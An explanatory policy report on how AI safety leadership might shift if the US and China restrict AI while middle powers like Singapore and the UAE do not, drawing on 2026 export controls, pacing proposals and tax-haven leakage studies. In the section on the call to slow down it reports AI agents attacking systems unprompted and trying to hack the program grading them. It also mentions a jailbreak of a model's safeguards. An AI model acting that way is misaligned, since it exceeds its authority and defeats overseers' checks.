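# What happens to AI safety when leading powers restrict AI and middle powers do not

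## What does it mean for leading powers to restrict AI while other countries do not?

Each country sets its own rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and nothing obliges them to agree. The United States and China, where companies build almost all of the most capable AI models, could tightly restrict advanced AI while smaller states such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore leave it largely alone. Some of the restricted work would then stop, some would continue at home within the rules, and some would move to countries without such limits. Work on AI safety might move, stay where it is, or decline. This work includes researching why models misbehave, testing for dangerous abilities, and drafting rules that other countries copy.

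No such split exists yet, because as of December 2026 neither leading power tightly limits how capable a model its companies may build. Both have been more concerned with who can use the models. The most visible example came in June 2026, when two leading American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The effects of tight limits on development are a matter of conjecture, though older cases such as tax havens and stem-cell research offer some guidance.

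### Models, chips and weights

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of data. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute usually means those chips and the software and data centres around them, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

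A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so which models count changes as new ones appear. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, uses a compute threshold and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier models by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and sets no fixed number. Developers can tell before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, so they can also choose to stay just below it, which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns about. A capability definition gives them no exact number to stay below, but nobody can be sure whether a model meets it until the model exists.

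Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, producing open-weight models that anyone can download, run and alter. A government can order a company to switch off an online service, but it cannot recall files that people all over the world have already copied. Ability can also spread without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives the weaker model part of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to repeat all of the original work.

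An export control requires government permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Advanced chips are an obvious target, since a country without them cannot train a frontier model or run one for many users. The US government widened its chip controls in 2023. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, counts these controls among the policies that shaped the later American AI deals with the Gulf states.

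### Leading powers, middle powers and neutral hubs

The leading powers are the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* credits the United States with forty notable models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters (linked groups of the chips that train and run models), China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had about 10 percent. These figures are old for this field, but the broad picture had not changed by October 2026, when *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) still found a large share of the top researchers, computing power and investment in both countries.

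A middle power has money, talent or a place in the AI supply chain, but no frontier model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) counts a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer headquartered there had trained a model at California's compute threshold by 30 July 2026, and if it still has some say in how people use and regulate models. France and Canada are borderline cases because their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, release general-purpose models, but the estimated compute used to train them is below that threshold. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, though a group of them might keep some freedom of choice.

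A neutral hub is a small state that does business with both leading powers and promotes its stable, light rules. Singapore is the clearest case. At the end of a visit to China in November 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country wants to stay open to American, Chinese and other technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Companies from both sides have opened offices there, and Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, asks whether it could become Asia's neutral hub. This neutrality has limits. A senior US official praised Singapore's data centres as the standard for others to meet, but the US government had recently listed the country as a higher-than-normal risk for the diversion of chips to China (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

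The UAE also deals with both sides, but it offers money and large sites. The first phase of its biggest project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster with the American company OpenAI as its main tenant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* describes the project and why it worried some American lawmakers. G42, an Emirati AI company, once held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and the lawmakers feared that chips or model weights could end up in China. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore advises American officials to assume that the Emirati government has an interest in hedging between the United States and China.

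The United Kingdom is a close American ally rather than a neutral hub. Its main strength is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025. Britain could plausibly lead on safety without hosting any frontier companies, but it cannot make frontier AI safe through domestic law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny people in the country the benefits of AI while barely reducing the risk to the world. So a company deciding where to register might look to Singapore, one that needs a very large data centre might look to the UAE, and a safety researcher might prefer London.

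These countries could be permissive mostly by doing nothing. Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required a model's developer to have it evaluated. If the United States and China tightened their rules tomorrow, the gap would open at once, without any government having decided to become a haven (a place that attracts an activity because its rules are looser).

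*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests that three large jurisdictions, including the United States and the EU, could discourage much of the regulatory arbitrage in AI if they shared common minimum rules. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or just its legal form, to escape a rule. The paper's estimate is a judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, a pact between the United States and China alone would be one member short of the number needed.

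### Four kinds of restriction

"Restricting AI" can mean quite different things, and each would push something different abroad.

Limits on development govern which models a company may build. A government might cap the compute in a training run, require a licence, or order pacing, a deliberate slowing of progress so that safety work can keep up. Such limits would give a laboratory a motive to move its researchers, its training runs, and perhaps the whole company abroad. Industry has used this prospect to argue against much milder rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and treats the warning as part of a mistaken case for giving up safety rules. A company that wants to leave may also not be allowed to. The essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a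 president would probably block the departure of a major AI company, because the government would find it hard to force the company back afterwards.

A government that sets conditions on release lets a company build a model but requires tests, safeguards or official approval before the public can use it. According to *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026), both leading powers are moving this way. A company that faces a six-month review at home might keep its laboratory there but open its service in Singapore first, if the wording of the rule allows it. A condition on sales in the home market does not restrict foreign launches, whereas a condition on the company applies wherever it launches. The company could also launch nowhere and use the model for its own research, which is harder for outsiders to see.

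When a leading power instead limits foreign access to its models, customers abroad have to look elsewhere. They can turn to a rival supplier, and Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays the concern that American limits would send them to China. They can also run an open-weight model on their own machines. That option may narrow, because Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. If both leading powers closed their best models to foreigners, a middle power would have to use older models or pay to develop weaker ones of its own. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe the result as a world of AI haves and have-nots.

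Limits on inputs concern chips, electricity and sites for data centres. If a leading power refused planning permission or power connections at home, the data centres would be built elsewhere, and the Gulf states would be obvious candidates. Limits on selling chips to foreigners instead make companies move to where they can get chips. Manus, an AI start-up from China, relocated to Singapore. The company has not publicly explained the move, but KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups* points to easier access to chips and a steadier regulatory system. Operating abroad does not necessarily put a data centre beyond the reach of American law. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that Washington has since announced rules, on 16 November 2026, that stop data centres outside the United States from using advanced AI chips to supply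 computing power to companies headquartered in China.

These restrictions can also undermine one another, or block ways around one another. A cap on training gives a laboratory a reason to move abroad, but an export control on chips can leave it without the hardware to train there. Leakage, the amount of a restricted activity that moves abroad, depends on the combination of restrictions. It also depends on what has to move, since a file of model weights can cross a border in hours, while a large data centre takes years to build.

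### Shift, fragment or degrade

Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Safety leadership means doing the best research on how to make AI safe, running the most trusted tests and writing the rules that others copy. This leadership could change in three ways if leading powers restrict AI and other countries do not.

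Leadership shifts if the best research, tests and rules start to come from new places. New institutes and conferences are weak evidence of this, because a government can fund them even if no one relies on their work. Stronger evidence would be American or Chinese regulators accepting test results from an institute in a third country instead of running their own tests. This would show that regulators in the countries with the frontier companies trust the institute's work.

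Leadership on AI safety fragments if several bodies use incompatible tests and share little, but the number of bodies alone doesn't show that this has happened. Several governments' testing bodies already belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run joint tests. In July 2026, 29 countries including Russia and Brazil signed an agreement to found a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The two organizations could still share methods and results. A model that passed one body's test and failed another's, with no shared data to explain why, would be evidence of fragmentation. Sharing is still limited. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable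 arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Safety degrades if developers and governments take less care over the most capable systems, wherever those systems come from. A shortened test at a leading laboratory in California could therefore do much more harm to safety than a careless start-up with a weak model in a permissive country. This means safety can start to degrade in the restricting countries themselves, if their governments loosen the rules for fear of losing companies. Bengio and colleagues call the general pattern a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety precautions to gain an advantage. One sign of it is a fall in the share of frontier models that outside testers examine before release. If that share fell after countries' rules diverged, researchers would still need to compare the fall with the earlier trend, since faster releases could leave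 less time for testing even if every country had the same rules.

The three outcomes can occur together, with leadership shifting and fragmenting while care at the frontier falls. A body in London might come to run the world's most trusted tests, while a rival in Shanghai certifies models by methods that nobody in London can inspect and a laboratory in Abu Dhabi releases a frontier model that neither has seen. The leading powers' limits might also hold and their own institutes stay ahead, and then none of the three would happen.

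## What have the United States and China restricted so far, and how did others respond?

Neither the United States nor China limits AI development yet, but both have restricted AI in other ways. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer an AI service to the public. The US government has mostly relied on chip controls, requests and voluntary commitments, but in June 2026 it issued a binding order that denied foreigners access to two American models. The order lasted only 18 days, but it is the closest thing so far to a test of how other countries respond when a leading power cuts off access to some of its best AI.

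### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

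Three days later the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. The order applied everywhere outside the country and to foreigners inside it, including, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Earlier controls had covered AI chips, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this order as the first known American use of export-control powers on an AI model.

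The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official said that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to hold back the release, and that the model had to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. Anthropic gave a different account, in which the model was Fable 5 and researchers at Amazon had got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

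Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. If the result is correct, foreigners could still get the ability described in the Amazon report from a Chinese supplier despite the order. The result does not address the official's other worry, that models as strong as Mythos 5 were arriving before the government could defend itself against them.

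The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with working to address the risks. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Although the order concerned foreigners, it also changed how Anthropic tests and releases models at home. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for their tests.

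In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that the essay endorsed binding tests before release and that the government then invoked "exactly that authority" against Anthropic. This overstates the similarity, because an export control restricts who may use a model, and the government can impose one without publishing any test that the model has to pass.

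### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June.

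Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each participant and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government, and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. After more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced a general launch. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July that the administration had approved it. A White House official denied this, saying that companies do not need permission. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

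The official was right on paper. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a scheme in which companies may give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). The order rules out any compulsory federal licence. David Sacks, the chief White House adviser on AI, had pressed for this because he believed licensing would let the biggest laboratories shape the rules in their own favour. But the official who spoke to Axios in June said the export-control letter was sent because Anthropic had just turned down a request to pause. OpenAI received a request less than two weeks later. It could legally have refused, but it would have risked getting a similar letter.

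### Did other countries respond to the order?

Graylin and Rosenwasser point to three launches outside the United States within days of the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, and the Japanese company Sakana AI launched the product Fugu Ultra. They argue that none of this was coincidence and that all three launches were meant to show customers how to escape dependence on the United States, which is a stronger claim than the timing supports.

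Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, puts the model at 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and notes that it is similar in size to the earlier GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. A model of that size can't be trained in a day, so Z.ai could at most have responded to the order by bringing the launch forward or rewriting the announcement. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's promise of "no regional limits, technical access without borders", which would fit a response to the order. But the phrase also describes the licence, which lets people anywhere use and alter the model, so Z.ai might have written the same thing before the order.

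According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Rio's model appeared a day after Z.ai's. The city built it on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting an existing model takes far less time than training a new one, but the order came on a Friday evening and the model appeared that Sunday, which left little time even for that. Graylin and Rosenwasser quote nothing from the city about its motives, so any connection between the order and the model's release is a guess.

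The evidence is best for Sakana AI, because the company described the same product before and after the order. Fugu is a language model that splits a task into parts and passes them to other companies' models. Sakana AI invited people to test it in April 2026, when a version named Fugu Ultra already existed, and promoted it as a way to get better results without managing accounts at several suppliers. The launch announcement of 22 June, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, instead promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and names Fable and Mythos. The order changed how Sakana AI advertised Fugu, which had already been in development for months.

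Fugu also offers less independence than the slogan suggests. If one supplier cuts off access, the system can send the work to another. But The Decoder (2026) reports criticism that Fugu still depends on the models in its pool, and that Sakana AI used American ones such as Claude Opus for its benchmark results. Fable 5 was never in the pool, because the public could not use it at the time. If the US government closed off every strong American model, Fugu could use only the models that remained, which would be a much bigger problem for customers than losing one company's models.

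Customers began using Chinese models long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of the traffic in late 2024. By mid-2026 they had about 61 percent of the use of the top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Those developers may not be typical of AI users, but the order came too late to explain most of the rise. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, a model from the UAE, also build on China's Qwen. The order gave governments and companies another reason to use Chinese models, but nobody has measured how much it increased their use.

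Eighteen days was too short a time to show whether people would have moved as well. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, but the order locked out a smaller share because some of them are American citizens. If the order had lasted a year, a laboratory that could not let many of its engineers use its best model would still have had a strong reason to employ them somewhere else. A year-long order could also have cut off foreign testers, such as the British institute that had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

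### The call to slow down

The June measures concerned who could use finished models. In September 2026, the debate turned to how fast companies should build new ones, after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing AI development. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

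He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can raise legal problems.
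- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have. A company's own promise can cover its laboratories in every country where it works, but an agreement between governments leaves out any country that doesn't sign, which could include a permissive middle power.

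ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement that every country test its models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. Amodei compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification, because inspectors can count missiles, while much of the work of improving a model happens inside ordinary data centres.

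Other industry leaders agreed, at least in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said his company would have them too, and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow down. According to ABC News, the obstacles are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and pushback from President Trump, whose administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Any of these companies could have slowed down on its own, but their leaders made most of the plan depend on rivals and governments acting too. Their support is therefore weak evidence of what any of them would do alone.

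The administration did accept some of these ideas in a voluntary form. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors can find that a company trains models carelessly, but the commitments do not limit what it trains.

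The results with China were more modest. Before the two governments held talks on AI in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to discuss pacing and agree on what counts as an urgent safety concern. That month, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments understand an accident quickly, but it doesn't restrict what either can build.

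In November Amodei moved from company promises to proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a five-part American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from ever becoming complete, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. Only the speed limits and the pacing would restrict development itself. By then evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, and the company had taken further voluntary steps toward the framework. Amodei still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. For the same reason, he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China, although the controls may make China less willing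 to agree.

### China's assessments and filings

China regulated AI services earlier than the United States did. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it began regulating the algorithms that recommend content in 2021, then added rules on synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The product must display the filing number. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist the company, which is responsible for what its model produces.

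Companies had filed more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and they use it against the American argument that rules at home would give China the lead. The number shows that the system lets many models through, but not how many the regulator refused or delayed, or how well the assessments detect dangerous abilities. The assessments are partly meant to control content, and a model can meet the content rules and still be good at hacking.

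The duty also begins only when a company serves the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a stronger model and use it for its own research without falling under the rule. China's rule on release is firmer than that of the United States, where a company may decline federal testing, but it gives a Chinese laboratory little reason to train its models abroad.

### Which measures are binding

| Measure | What it restricts | Binding? |
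|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign access | Yes, until 30 June 2026 |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | Release | No |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Release | No, companies choose whether to take part |
| China's security assessment and filing | Release | Yes |
| US chip controls, including the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres | Inputs | Yes |
| China's advice to its laboratories not to buy American H200 chips | Inputs | Officially discouraged |
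| White House Accord | Internal checks at companies, which fall under none of the four kinds | No |
| Speed limits and pacing in Amodei's plan | Development | No, a proposal only |

American states have added rules of their own. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, among other duties. New York's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres in June, but it still needed the governor's signature at the start of July. The moratorium would limit inputs, but builders could avoid it by going to another state, without having to go as far as the Gulf.

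China's advice on H200 chips shows that a government may limit AI inputs for reasons unrelated to safety. The US government had approved limited exports of these chips, which are better than the ones Chinese companies can buy at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Beijing wanted to push demand toward Chinese chipmakers, and they take this as a sign that China is not racing for the most capable AI at any cost. But Beijing could equally be betting that it can win a longer race with its own hardware.

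Neither the United States nor China has a measure in force that caps AI development. A laboratory that left the United States today might escape a request to delay a release, but it is already free to train larger models at home. Legally binding US federal measures have so far mainly restricted foreigners' access to American chips and models. This report considers the reverse situation, in which the leading powers would restrict their own laboratories and foreigners would remain free.

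## What do tax havens show about rules that some countries refuse?

If the United States and China restricted their AI laboratories, some of the work would move to countries without limits. Whether the restrictions still reduced harm would depend on how much work moved and how dangerous it was there. Nobody can measure either for AI yet, but governments have spent decades trying to tax money that can leave the country, and economists have measured where some of it went.

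### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose a rule ends an amount A of some activity in the country that adopts it, and each unit of the activity used to cause harm h. Harm at home falls by A × h. But a share L of the activity, the leakage, moves abroad, and each unit there does k times as much harm because oversight is weaker. This adds A × L × k × h of harm, so the net reduction is

A × h × (1 − L × k)

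If a fifth of the activity moves (L = 0.2) and becomes three times as harmful (k = 3), then L × k is 0.6, and the rule achieves 40 percent of the intended reduction in harm. If half of it moves at the same k, L × k is 1.5, and total harm rises by half the amount that the government hoped to remove. With k = 3, the rule leaves total harm unchanged when a third of the activity moves.

The value of k can also be below 1. A laboratory that moved to a country with fewer engineers and older chips might build a weaker and less dangerous model. In that case the rule would help even if every laboratory left.

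The formula suits harms that add up, such as lost tax. If nine out of ten equally rich tax evaders stop, the treasury recovers nine-tenths of the money. But the risk of an AI catastrophe may depend mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose ten careful, equally active developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If a rule stopped all ten, but one equally active developer with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe set up abroad, activity would fall by 90 percent while the risk rose slightly.

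Someone who already knew how careless that developer was could set L to 0.1 and k to 10, and the formula would correctly show no gain. A regulator would more likely estimate k from typical foreign developers, and that average could miss the careless one. All of these numbers are illustrative.

### Where the money went

Companies can shift profits without moving much else. A subsidiary in a low-tax country might own a patent and charge the rest of the group for using it, so the profit appears in the subsidiary's accounts. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimated how much profit multinationals shift by using national statistics to compare the wages and profits of foreign-owned firms with those of local firms. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms typically make 20 to 30 cents of pre-tax profit for each dollar they pay in wages, slightly less than local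 firms do. In havens, local firms make 30 to 40 cents and foreign-owned firms make roughly ten times as much. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms make $8.

Part of the gap in profitability could be real, for example if foreign-owned firms in havens use more machinery, but Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital could explain at most a tenth of it. They concluded that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens, or about $616 billion. American companies shifted more than half of theirs, and other companies about a quarter. A separate method, based on payments between countries, gave similar totals.

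The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study confused ordinary tax competition among developed countries with tax evasion through rogue ones. It compared this to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida as if they were hiding income in the Cayman Islands. The objection concerns whether the companies did anything wrong, but their home governments lose the revenue either way. The Florida comparison also assumes that somebody moves, whereas foreign companies book far more profit in Ireland than their staff and equipment there would suggest.

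The 36 percent measures where profits were after decades of competition, not how much profit moved in response to one rule, so it is not an estimate of L. It also leaves out what high-tax countries did to keep companies at home. The average corporate tax rate fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018, and Tørsløv and colleagues name international competition as one reason. If governments weaken a rule because they fear leakage, measured leakage may stay low while the rule achieves less.

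A 2009 crackdown on bank secrecy comes closer to an estimate of L, because it began on a known date. That April the G20, a group of large economies, told each haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions. Every haven agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) describes a conversation that one of France's richest people then had with a wealth manager about $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after recordings of the conversation became public.

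To find out whether other depositors reacted the same way, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, broken down by the depositor's country. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Companies owned many of these deposits and had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, evaders withdrew about 22 percent of their money.

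Most of that money seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by an average of 1.2 percent in each haven that still had no treaty with it. The rise was 1.8 percent in havens that had also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing interest.

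Johannesen and Zucman found that treaties had no effect on deposits that banks hold with one another, which evaders do not use. This suggests that the pattern did not come from a general decline in banking in the havens that signed. Their evidence that money left those havens is stronger than their evidence about where it went. When they allowed for separate yearly changes in every depositor's country and every haven, they still found the withdrawals but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

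So roughly a fifth of evaders' money moved in response to the treaties, and L was probably close to 1 for that part. The rest stayed where it was, perhaps because the treaties were weak. A tax authority could request information only about a particular person whom it already had good grounds to suspect. From 2006 to 2010, the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. These counted towards the required 12 but did not help the countries that were losing tax revenue. A permissive country could likewise join several AI safety agreements without having to stop anything that a developer wants to do there.

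### The last haven

The G20 countries dealt with havens through separate treaties, so one haven could refuse while others agreed. *Fighting multiple tax havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) explains why this approach gets harder with each haven that closes. Havens compete for customers, which keeps their fees down. When one closes, the others can charge more, so they have more to lose by closing too.

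In their model, a high-tax country pays two havens to give up the business. Some of the country's capital never leaves. Some would use only one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, and the rest goes wherever the fee is lowest. The following numbers are invented, but the results follow from the model's formulas:

- People in the high-tax country own $100 billion, and the tax would cost them 3 percent of it.
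- $60 billion never leaves the country.
- Each haven has $10 billion of loyal capital.
- The remaining $20 billion goes to the cheaper haven.

While both havens are open, each earns $300 million on average. A haven can always earn that much by charging its loyal customers the full 3 percent, and competition for the other $20 billion removes any profit above that. Suppose the government offers each haven $300 million to close, on condition that both accept. If either refuses, both stay open, so neither can hold out to become the only haven left. Each therefore compares the offer with the $300 million it already earns, and closing both costs the government $600 million.

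The government could also bargain with one haven at a time. The first still closes for $300 million, but the second then has no competitor. It could charge the full 3 percent on its own $10 billion and on the $20 billion whose owners used to shop around, so it will not close for less than $900 million. The two payments total $1.2 billion, which equals the extra tax the government could collect on the $40 billion that used to leave. The country's citizens also lose the low fees they paid while the havens competed, so the country is worse off overall.

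Stopping after one closure would not help. The government would pay $300 million and collect $300 million more in tax, while its citizens paid $600 million more in taxes and fees combined. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, closing only one of the two havens never benefits the high-tax country. The advantage of a joint offer over separate deals would be even larger if neither haven had any loyal customers. Competition would then leave both with no profit, so a joint offer would cost nothing, but the last haven in a series of separate deals would still demand a full monopoly profit.

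In the model, if a joint deal is impossible, it is best to start with the biggest haven because this lowers the total cost. Governments had mostly signed their recent treaties with smaller havens instead. The deposits that Johannesen and Zucman tracked fit part of this theory, because money did flow to havens that had signed few treaties. Johannesen and Zucman also recommend one agreement that covers every haven at once. Their data do not include fees, so they can't show whether the remaining havens became more expensive.

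Whether a haven can resist international pressure also depends on what investors expect. In *Coordination and the Fight Against Tax Havens*, Konrad and Stolper model this as a coordination problem between a haven and its investors. The haven can bear the cost of the pressure only if it earns enough from investors, but they have little reason to come if they expect it to give in. This helps explain why some havens stay rich while others attract almost no money. An AI company would have even more reason to worry, because a new data centre takes years to build and the host country could change its rules before the centre opens.

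The last permissive country with enough chips and electricity could be in the same position as the second haven. The United States and China might persuade four out of five candidates to copy their limits, only for every developer who wants to avoid those limits to move to the fifth. If the risk depends mostly on the least careful developer, the four agreements might reduce it very little.

### What large countries achieved

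Governments did better against tax havens once they stopped relying on requests about named people and adopted automatic exchange. Under this system, banks report foreigners' accounts to their own government, which passes the data to the depositors' home countries even if no one suspects the depositors of evasion. Johannesen and Zucman urged the G20 to adopt it, and pointed out that most developed countries already had automatic bank reporting at home without great practical difficulty.

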